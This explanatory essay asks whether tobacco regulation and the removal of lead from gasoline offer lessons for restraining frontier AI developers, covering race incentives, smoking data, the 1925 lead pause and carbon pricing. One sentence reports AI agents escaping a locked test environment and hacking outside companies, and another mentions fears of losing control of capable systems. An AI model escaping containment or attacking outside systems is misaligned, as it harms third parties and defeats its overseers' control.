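# Do the regulation of tobacco and of fossil fuels offer precedents for restraining AI developers?

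## What would make tobacco or fossil fuel regulation a precedent for AI?

Cigarette makers and fossil fuel companies sold very harmful products and resisted regulation for decades. Governments eventually restrained the two industries to very different degrees. Smoking has fallen steeply in many rich countries, while the world's carbon emissions kept growing. Scholars, campaigners and government advisers now look to both histories for guidance on AI, and in particular on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyze images and do much else, whereas older AI software did a single job.

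### What developers do and why they hurry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on the data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Next they fine-tune the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalizing the ones they don't, running tests in between. Finally, they build the model into a product such as a chatbot, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

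A developer has to earn that money back from customers who can choose rival models. If it delays a model for more testing, it risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

Suppose two developers can each release a new model now or test it for six more months. If both test, each earns a profit of 3. If both release now, each earns 2, because they split the same customers and some of the untested models misbehave. If one releases while the other tests, the early one earns 4 and the late one earns 1. Each developer earns more by releasing now whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both release and earn 2, though each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. Developers in a race to deploy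 face the same kind of incentive, so each releases sooner, or with less testing, than it would if its rivals waited.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind leaned more toward the unsafe option, and players also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game has no shareholders and no real product, so it is modest evidence about companies. Still, these players responded to a rival's good behavior, which changes nothing in the arithmetic above, and their response leaves some room for agreements.

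One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, however, expected developers to want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has less faith in such motives. In a passage from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood reproduces, he predicts that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on safety and says legislation is the only solution.

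### Four terms from economics and law

An externality is a harm from a product that falls on people other than its buyer and seller. When someone uses an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate, the harm falls on the classmate rather than on the company or its customer.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which large companies promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. People often disagree about whether a proposal restrains an industry or serves it. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's answer to critics who see capture in nearly all regulation. He said that it depends on what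 the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones.

Several AI developers called in 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies that slow down together may be breaking competition law, so the developers asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, which is legal permission for competitors to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown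 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

Preemption happens when a higher government's law overrides state or local laws. For example, weaker federal rules on tobacco displaced those of American states that wanted to act firmly. This example comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested and which draws on both the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

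### The two older industries

A few large companies sell most cigarettes, and their own customers suffer most of the harm. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, says that smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. Smoke also harms the relatives and coworkers who breathe it, and their illness is an externality in the strict sense. Lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, so a generation of smokers can look healthy while the damage builds up.

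Fossil fuels have far more sellers, including listed oil companies, state-owned producers and coal mines, and almost everybody buys from them, at least through their electricity bills. Soot and smog hurt people who live nearby, sometimes within days. Carbon dioxide spreads around the planet and much of it stays in the air for centuries, so the warming also affects people who burned very little fuel and people not yet born. Scientists could forecast this harm long before anyone could observe most of it. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, already linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. They also cite the Stern Review, a study for the British government, which put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the long-term cost of failing to cut them at 5%, possibly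 as much as 20%. By these estimates, the world as a whole gains by cutting emissions, but a single country may not, since it pays for all of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else.

### Three senses of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow when the same question of law comes up again. No decision about tobacco or fossil fuels would settle how governments may restrain AI developers. Statutes on cigarette labels cover only cigarettes, and the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 settlement between US states and the largest cigarette companies, binds only the companies that joined it. General principles of liability apply across products, and courts rely on them when legislators have written nothing specific, but a judge would apply them to an AI developer based on the facts of that developer's case.

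Campaigners usually use "precedent" more loosely, to mean proof that restraint is possible. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, are encouraged that the United States has faced down powerful industries before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in a similar way to support a mechanism for pausing large AI training runs. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no government can restrain a rich and well-connected industry, and this matters because people so often describe the AI race as unstoppable. But a counterexample doesn't show how likely restraint is, or which tool worked.

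Anyone drafting a law needs more than that. They need a causal lesson, which states what result a measure produced, how, and under what conditions. For example, Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings on cigarette packs would have changed smoking more than the single cautious line that American law first required. If they are right, the warning works because the person who reads it is the one whose lungs are at risk, and that person can decide not to buy the pack. An equally strong warning on a chatbot would do nothing for a hospital whose network a criminal attacks with the chatbot's help. The lesson from tobacco would still be true, but it would not apply to this case because the person who sees the warning is not the one at risk.

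Two industries are too few to establish such lessons by counting successes and failures. Tobacco and fossil fuels differ in their sellers, buyers and politics, and in how the harm physically occurs, so the only way to draw lessons is to trace how each measure worked and ask whether the same steps could occur with AI. Failures are informative too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that draw on the history of nuclear weapons and power for lessons about AI, counts warnings about what will not work among the benefits of studying that history.

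Writers disagree about how useful the comparison is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) finds it useful because calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and similar calls now feature in debates about AI. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the comparison fits poorly, because the cigarette companies' strategy was to make settled evidence of harm look uncertain, while AI executives advertise the catastrophes that their products might cause.

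### Five conditions for a lesson to carry over

*AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, warns against adopting any of them without reflection. One safeguard is to decide what a case must have in common with AI before drawing lessons from it. Five conditions matter most, and a case can meet each of them more or less fully.

Regulators and courts act more readily when somebody *can show the harm*. Researchers could show the harm of cigarettes by comparing smokers with non-smokers. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Some harms from AI are also documented. In July 2026, Axios reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. But nobody can make a similar comparison for the harm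 that many researchers fear most, humans losing control of a far more capable system, because it has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may turn out to be useless or damaging, while waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. As a partial solution, Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules designed to produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose.

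It also helps if *users have a substitute*. A smoker who quits must fight an addiction but doesn't need a replacement for cigarettes to stay warm or get to work. A household that heats with gas needs another heating system before it can stop burning gas, and somebody has to pay for it. For AI, whether users have a substitute depends on the rule. A ban on chatbots would take away a tool that hundreds of millions of people use, while a delay to the next model would leave them with the current one, which is a good substitute for most purposes. However, a patient waiting for a drug that the next model might have helped to find could reasonably object to the delay.

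Enforcement is easier when *few firms or supply points need controlling*. The 1998 tobacco settlement was able to reshape the American cigarette business because it covered the four largest companies, which made up most of the industry. Frontier AI development also appears concentrated, since training runs are expensive and need many chips. In 2024 the United States and China together produced almost nine in ten of the models that the research group Epoch AI counts as notable. This concentration weakens after release, however, because other developers can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a strong one, a technique known as distillation. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also cannot recall them.

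A rule also needs *inspectors who can check compliance*. Anyone can check the health warning on a pack of cigarettes in a shop. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how a developer tests its models, or to examine the unreleased models it uses internally. One response is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model. This gives inspectors a number to check, but the number can become a less accurate measure of danger. Developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

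Lastly, a restraint holds up better when *those outside it cannot take the gains*. Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to firms or countries that the restriction does not bind. Bommasani and colleagues note that the United States can regulate its tobacco market even with some smuggling. Americans who quit smoking get the health benefit whatever smokers abroad do. A developer that pauses while a competitor carries on may lose its customers and its technical lead, and the public still faces the competitor's model. Axios found that American companies and policymakers fear this, and worry above all about China. A government acting alone can gather evidence, inspect laboratories and set rules for firms on its own territory, but it has much less power over what a foreign rival does while domestic firms pause.

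## What did tobacco regulation achieve, and how long did it take?

Cigarettes meet most of the five conditions better than AI does. Even so, most of the measures against smoking arrived decades after the evidence.

### From the first studies to the first warning

A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. German researchers published such studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1939 and 1943. English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the medical evidence. The link reached a wide scientific audience only in 1950. In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun counts five case-control studies published within nine months that year, all associating cigarettes with lung cancer in men.

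The two largest studies were by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. Doll and Hill (1950) summarized the American result alongside their own in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. In the American study, only 1.3% of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of hospital patients without the disease. In the British study, two of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases.

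Case-control studies can mislead if patients misremember their habits or if the comparison group is unusual. Researchers therefore also ran cohort studies, which record who smokes at the start and then count deaths over the following years. By 1964 the committee advising the US Surgeon General had 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies of lung cancer. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how the committee reasoned, gives the combined figures. In the case-control studies, the odds of lung cancer were 5.4 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and the lowest of the seven results was 4.9 times.

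The committee also considered two studies by the American Tobacco Company that found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. It dismissed them because they compared people healthy enough to hold a job with the whole population, and because they had no record of which workers smoked.

Congress responded within two years. From January 1966, every cigarette pack sold in the United States had to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." Stronger measures took far longer, as this table shows.

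| Measure | Year | Years after the 1950 studies | Years after the 1964 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warning on packs | 1966 | 16 | 2 |
| First rise in the US federal cigarette tax since 1951 | 1983 | 33 | 19 |
| New York City's ban on smoking in nearly all bars and restaurants | 2002 | 52 | 38 |
| Plain packaging in Australia, the first country to require it | 2012 | 62 | 48 |
| Ban by birth year in the Maldives | 2025 | 75 | 61 |
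| Ban by birth year in the United Kingdom | 2027 | 77 | 63 |

The dates are for prominent early cases, and some places acted sooner. Several American states raised their cigarette taxes in the 1960s, and Minnesota restricted indoor smoking in 1975. Still, the measure that cost the companies least came first, and the official report came 14 years after the studies that had shown the harm. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a similar delay would span many generations of models.

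### Warnings

A pack warning works by informing the smoker and repeating the message each time they reach for a cigarette. The 1966 warning was small, cautiously worded and printed on the side of the pack, and nobody tested it in an experiment. The best evidence about warnings comes from a later trial of much stronger ones.

Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to four weeks of cigarette packs with either large pictures of smoking's effects or only a text warning on the side. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

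Random assignment makes it likely that the pictures caused the difference. But four weeks is too short to tell how many people quit for good, and a smoker who sees the same picture for years may stop noticing it. The trial supports Bommasani and colleagues' argument that a bolder warning would have achieved more in 1966, although the measured gain was only a few smokers in every hundred.

### Taxes

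A tax makes each pack more expensive, so some smokers quit, others smoke less, and some teenagers never start. *Effectiveness of Tax and Price Policies for Tobacco Control*, a 2011 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, covered studies that mostly compared smoking across places and years with different prices. Estimates of the price elasticity of demand in rich countries clustered around −0.4, meaning that a 10% price increase reduced consumption by about 4%. About half of the reduction came from people quitting or not starting.

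With an elasticity of −0.4, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 4% (0.4 × 10%). Suppose a pack costs $8, of which $3 is tax, and a town buys 1,000 packs a week. To raise the price by 10%, to $8.80, the government has to add 80 cents to the tax, an increase of about 27%. The town then buys about 960 packs. Its smokers spend $8,448 a week instead of $8,000, and the government collects $3,648 instead of $3,000. A cigarette tax can therefore both reduce smoking and raise revenue, which helps to explain its appeal to finance ministries.

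Multiplying the elasticity by the percentage price increase overstates the effect of large increases. If the elasticity stays at −0.4, doubling the price multiplies consumption by 2 to the power −0.4, or about 0.76, so consumption falls by about 24%, not 40%.

These sums also depend on smokers continuing to buy from legal shops. The Maldives roughly doubled its import duty on cigarettes in late 2024, and legal imports fell by 77.5% the next year, but smoking did not fall nearly as much. Hameed (2026), in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*, describes smokers switching to rolling tobacco and to cheaper smuggled brands, which sellers advertised openly on social media. A parliamentary committee found that smuggled cigarettes had overtaken legal ones. In July 2026 the government halved the duty, expecting the price of a pack to fall from about 250 rufiyaa to 125 (roughly $16 to $8).

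A high tax therefore needs customs officers who can stop smuggling, and a small country with a sudden, steep increase did not manage it.

### Smoke-free laws

Warnings and taxes are meant to protect smokers, who can seem to have chosen the risk. Laws against smoking indoors also protect the people around them. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. The public could then see people who had never bought a cigarette, such as waiters, as victims of the industry.

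*The forgotten politics of “big tobacco”*, an essay in the American politics newsletter Slow Boring, argues that smoking bans mattered more than the long fight over advertising. Around 2000, Americans could smoke in nearly any bar. Most customers didn't smoke and disliked the smell, but owners catered to smokers, whose addiction made them care more about where they could smoke. New York City's 2002 ban looked radical and drew complaints, but it caused little or no backlash at the polls, and similar bans soon covered most states. Even in Texas, which has no statewide ban, more than 100 municipalities passed restrictions. In 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, with the Senate voting 79 to 17 in favor.

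The essay attributes much of this success to annoyance, with medicine as the official reason. It contrasts smoking with large sugary drinks, which Michael Bloomberg also tried to restrict as mayor of New York. Nobody else suffers when a stranger drinks a soda, and Bloomberg made much less progress. This is one writer's interpretation, and the essay doesn't test it against other explanations, such as smokers already being a shrinking minority. But the timing fits, since the bans spread quickly once non-smokers had something of their own to gain.

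Smoke-free laws also helped smokers to quit. They leave fewer places to smoke, and a smoker who has to go outside for a cigarette may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) combined 26 studies of workplaces in four countries. Where employers banned smoking completely, the share of employees who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points, and those who continued smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Most of the studies did not assign bans at random, so part of the difference may come from employers who banned smoking because their staff were already quitting.

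Protection from second-hand smoke remains uneven worldwide. Euronews' *A third of the world’s population exposed to second-hand smoke* (2026) reports a study's estimate that 2.7 billion people, including 767 million children, still breathe other people's smoke.

AI can also harm bystanders, such as a classmate shown in a fake sexual picture or a hospital whose network a criminal attacks using AI. If the tobacco pattern holds, voters will support restraint sooner for harms like these than for risks that users appear to accept for themselves. Indoor smoking was an unusually easy case, though, because everyone in the room could smell the smoke and see who was smoking.

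### Plain packaging

Once governments had banned most tobacco advertising, the pack was one of the last places where a company could promote its brand. Since December 2012, Australia has required every brand to use the same drab brown pack, with the brand name in a standard typeface. The law is meant to make cigarettes less attractive, especially to the young, and to make the health warnings harder to overlook.

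In 2016 the Australian government published a review of the plain packaging law's first three years. The share of Australians aged 14 and over who smoked had fallen by about 2.2 percentage points. Using a large monthly survey and a statistical model that allowed for tax increases and the existing downward trend, analysts attributed 0.55 points, a quarter of the fall, to the new packs. Australia enlarged its picture warnings at the same time, so the estimate covers both changes. It also depends on how well the model predicted what would have happened otherwise, because there was no comparable population without the law. A half-point drop is small compared with the effect of a large tax rise, but it amounts to roughly 100,000 fewer smokers, and the policy costs the government very little.

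### How far smoking has fallen

In the United States, 42.4% of adults smoked in 1965, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, May 2026) reports preliminary figures from the federal health survey that put the share at 9.1% in 2025, with a margin of error from 8.6% to 9.7%. The share fell by almost four-fifths in 60 years, or a little over half a percentage point a year. The survey counts people as smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes and still smoke at least on some days.

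Nicotine use has fallen less than cigarette smoking has. In 2025, 6.7% of American adults used e-cigarettes, though some of them also smoked. The American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%* reports that 18.8% of adults used at least one tobacco product in 2024, a category that includes cigars and e-cigarettes.

Britain started with a higher smoking rate. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005. Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10* gives an official estimate of 9.8% for men and women together in 2025.

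The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) estimated that 33.1% of people aged 15 and over used tobacco of some kind, smoked or not, in 2000. It estimated 26.2% for 2010 and 19.5% for 2024, and projected 17.4% for 2030. Governments had aimed to cut the 2010 rate by 30%, to 18.3%, by 2025. The projection for 2025 was 19.2%, and at the current pace the world will reach the goal around 2028. The estimates rest on 2,034 national surveys, but only four of the surveys in the database dated from 2024, so the most recent figures come largely from extending earlier trends.

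The number of users has fallen more slowly than the percentage, because the world's population has grown. *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a release from WHO's office for the Americas (PAHO), gives 1.38 billion users in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024. South-East Asia accounts for more than half of the global decline, and tobacco use among men there dropped from 70% to 37%. Worldwide, 32.5% of men and 6.6% of women still use tobacco.

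### Sales bans by birth year

The newest measure is a lifetime ban on tobacco sales to anyone born after a fixed date. People who already smoke can keep buying cigarettes, and the legal market shrinks as they quit or die. No country has enforced such a ban long enough to measure its effect.

New Zealand passed the first national generational smoking ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before it could take effect. The Maldives became the first country to enforce one, as San Diego State University's *Maldives imposes generational smoking ban* notes. Since November 2025, nobody born on or after January 1, 2007 has been allowed to buy, sell or use tobacco there. WHO's *Passing the torch to a tobacco free generation* (2025) adds that the rule also applies to foreign visitors. The government kept the ban when it cut cigarette duty in July 2026, which made cigarettes cheaper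 for people old enough to buy them.

The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. From January 1, 2027, it will be an offense for shops across the country to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026), shopkeepers will check the customer's date of birth against that fixed date. Sellers who break the rule face a fixed penalty or prosecution, as do adults who buy tobacco for a younger person. In Vietnam, experts have proposed a similar ban for people born from 2010 onward, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Experts propose lifetime ban on tobacco sales for individuals born from 2010* (2026).

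The law's effects can only be forecast for now. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future* cites modeling in which smoking among Britons aged 14 to 30 falls from 11.2% in 2023 to practically zero by 2050, and the law prevents 154,800 deaths by 2100. Smoking kills about 60,000 people a year in England alone, so the deaths prevented over more than 70 years equal about two and a half years of England's current smoking deaths. The benefit comes late because today's teenagers would mostly have fallen ill in middle age or later. ASH campaigned for the law, and the forecast assumes that young people won't turn to illegal sellers, as many Maldivians did when prices rose.

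### Regulation, information and changing norms

Researchers can estimate the effect of a single tax or ban more easily than they can divide the whole decline in smoking among its causes. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026), an Associated Press story, credits taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes to smoking in public, without saying how much each contributed. In *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States*, Holford and colleagues (2014) compared actual smoking with a model in which Americans kept their habits from before 1964, and estimated that the changes since then had prevented 8 million early deaths by 2012. But they counted every change after the Surgeon General's report as tobacco control, so their estimate doesn't separate smokers who quit because of a tax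 from those who quit after reading a newspaper.

The federal survey found that 32.1% of American adults smoked in 1983, the year the federal tax first rose, and 22.5% in 2002, the year of New York's ban. The rate has fallen by 33 percentage points since 1965, with about 10 of those points lost before 1983, another 10 by 2002 and 13 since. Information probably caused most of the decline in the first period, when the main federal measures were a mild warning and, from 1971, a ban on broadcast advertising. As a rough estimate, its effect in those years alone would account for up to a third of the total decline, and it continued to reduce smoking afterward. The causes of the later declines are harder to separate because taxes, settlement costs, indoor bans and eventually e-cigarettes overlapped.

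Information and regulation also reinforce each other. Fewer smokers meant more voters who wanted smoke-free restaurants, and those restaurants in turn made smoking look less normal. The federal government also supplied some of the information. Its "Tips from Former Smokers" advertising campaign helped more than a million Americans quit, according to estimates cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The Trump administration has since ended the campaign and closed the office that ran it.

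Cigarettes remained legal and profitable throughout. At the usual elasticity, a company that raises its own price by 10% sells about 4% fewer packs but takes in 5.6% more money. Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, still made more than $10 billion in operating profit from smoked products in 2024. Regulators mostly targeted demand, by changing what smokers knew, what they paid and where they could smoke. Until the United States introduced premarket review of new tobacco products in 2009, American companies could bring out new cigarettes as fast as they liked. Pacing would restrict AI developers directly, and it would have to work while demand for their products was still growing.

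## Why did regulation remove lead from gasoline but not end the growth of carbon emissions?

From the 1970s, American regulators limited how much lead refiners could add to gasoline, a more direct restraint than they had ever placed on cigarette companies. Today no country sells leaded gasoline for cars. Governments have also spent decades trying to limit the carbon dioxide from burning gasoline, coal and natural gas, but global emissions are still at a record high.

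### The pause of 1925

Engines knock when fuel ignites too early, which wastes power. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, prevented knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, and the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors co-founded, soon took over the business.

In *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), the historians Rosner and Markowitz found that scientists had warned the government before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922 a chemistry professor wrote to the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. An official there opposed a government study because it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry's data. General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to investigate. By August 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to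 approve anything before the bureau published it.

That October, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released findings that cleared the fuel, but few independent scientists trusted them.

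In May 1925 the Surgeon General invited companies, labor groups and health experts to a conference in Washington, and Ethyl suspended sales. Rosner and Markowitz write that the company announced the suspension on May 20, at the end of the conference. The Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) wrote that sales stopped on May 5, at the Surgeon General's suggestion. In both accounts Ethyl stopped without a legal order.

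A spokesman for Ethyl told the conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and vital to industrial progress. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the health officials present thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof that it hurt people.

The Surgeon General appointed seven scientists to study leaded gasoline. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), they recall that he wanted an answer by January 1 if possible. They examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities. Some had worked with leaded gasoline for about two years, some had used ordinary gasoline, and others worked in factories full of lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, as long as regulations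 controlled the fuel's distribution and use. Leaded gasoline returned to the market in 1926, after production had stopped for more than nine months.

The committee knew its findings were limited. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that conditions could change once leaded gasoline became common, and it urged Congress to pay for further research. That public research never happened, and Ethyl and its own scientists carried out the later studies and reported no hazard. Even the safety rules were weak, since *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* was only a text that states could adopt.

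The pause stopped sales completely because one company controlled the additive. But a seven-month study of working adults could not detect the harm from a poison that accumulates over years and affects children most. When the committee found no proof of danger, sales resumed by default. Nobody had independent funding to continue the research, and until 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to stop sales again if the evidence changed. The committee also had no mandate to compare lead with other ways of preventing engine knock. Industry executives claimed there were no alternatives, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false.

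AI developers who agreed to a six-month pause could end up in the same position. Before stopping, they would need to settle what evidence would allow them to resume, who would pay to collect it, and who could halt them again.

### How the United States removed the lead

By the early 1970s, American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Regulation became possible because the Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuels and because carmakers adopted the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so the EPA required gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline. Cars with converters, which arrived with the 1975 models, had fuel inlets that fitted only unleaded nozzles.

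Lead would eventually have disappeared from gasoline as older cars wore out. To speed this up, the EPA issued a second rule in December 1973, this time on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule and later described the work in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), relied on evidence that children were swallowing lead in dirt and dust near busy roads. The EPA argued that the law allowed it to act without irrefutable proof of harm. Ethyl sued, and a three-judge panel set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. Regulators therefore no longer had to meet the standard of proof that had defeated Henderson in 1925.

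The industry predicted heavy costs. Its witnesses warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one small, old refinery that blamed the rule for its closure. According to Probe International (2011), American drivers in the mid-1980s paid about 2 cents a litre more for unleaded gasoline than for leaded, around half the difference Canadian economists had forecast. By 1990 the difference was 0.3 cents a litre, partly because leaded gasoline contained so little lead by then.

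*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the EPA tightened its limits on lead in gasoline. The 1979 and 1980 limits applied to large refiners, and small refiners had looser limits until 1983.

| From | Grams of lead allowed per gallon | Gasoline included in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 | All gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All gasoline |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
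| 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| 1996 | None | Ban |

The lead limit rose in 1982 only because the EPA stopped counting unleaded gasoline in the average. Under the earlier method, a refiner could meet the limit by selling more unleaded fuel without changing its leaded fuel.

From late 1982, refiners could also trade lead credits. Suppose two refineries each make a million gallons of leaded gasoline under the 1.1-gram limit, so each may use 1.1 million grams of lead. The modern refinery can remove lead for 1 cent a gram, while the older one would have to spend 3 cents. The modern refinery cuts its use to 0.8 million grams and sells credits for the remaining 300,000 grams at 2 cents each. It spends $3,000 on the cut and earns $6,000 from the credits. The older refinery pays $6,000 for the credits instead of $9,000 for new equipment. Together they still use the 2.2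 million grams the limit allows, but they spend $6,000 less on removing lead than they would have without trading.

In 1985 the EPA also introduced banking, which let refiners who cut lead early save credits and use them through 1987. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without them, and that banking sped up the phase-down. The flexibility probably also led to more violations, and it gave the EPA more enforcement work than it had expected.

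Deregulation nearly undid the rules before trading began. In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to loosen them, but in October 1982 the EPA tightened them. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how many refiners that had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s now opposed the White House's plan. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already bought the equipment to make gasoline with less lead, so they would gain if the limits stayed and their smaller competitors lost their exemptions. New health evidence from the Centers for Disease Control also made it harder for the administration to loosen the limits.

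An AI developer that has already paid for extensive safety testing would have a similar reason to support a rule that makes its rivals pay for it too. A company's self-interest in a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is good, though critics may call such support regulatory capture. The lead rules hurt small refiners, but they also gave the public cleaner air.

Between the late 1970s and the turn of the century, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell by 98%. Reductions of lead in food and paint contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the decline to the reduction of lead in gasoline. They were defending their own work, but the timing supports their claim. Blood lead levels fell in parallel with the use of lead in gasoline, and studies on six continents found the same pattern.

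Other countries followed at very different speeds. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, credits a partnership led by the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization with completing the phase-out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Ethyl's pause.

### How carbon pricing works

A carbon tax charges emitters a fixed amount for every tonne of carbon dioxide. The government issues a limited number of permits under a cap with tradable permits, each for one tonne, and emitters buy and sell them. Economists call both methods carbon pricing.

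Suppose two factories emit 100 tonnes each, and each could cut 40 tonnes. The cuts would cost the first factory $20 a tonne and the second $60. With a tax of $50 a tonne, the first factory makes its cuts because they cost less than the tax, while the second pays the tax. Total emissions fall from 200 tonnes to 160. The government could get the same result by giving each factory permits for 80 tonnes. The first would cut 40 tonnes and sell its 20 spare permits to the second, at a price between $20 and $60.

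The two methods give different results when costs change. If an invention lets the second factory cut emissions for $40 a tonne, it will do so to avoid the tax, and the total will fall to 120 tonnes. Under the cap, the total stays at 160 tonnes and permits become cheaper. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Lead credits limited the lead in an average gallon, so they fixed neither the price nor the total amount of lead, which could still rise if refiners sold more gallons.

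### What carbon pricing has achieved

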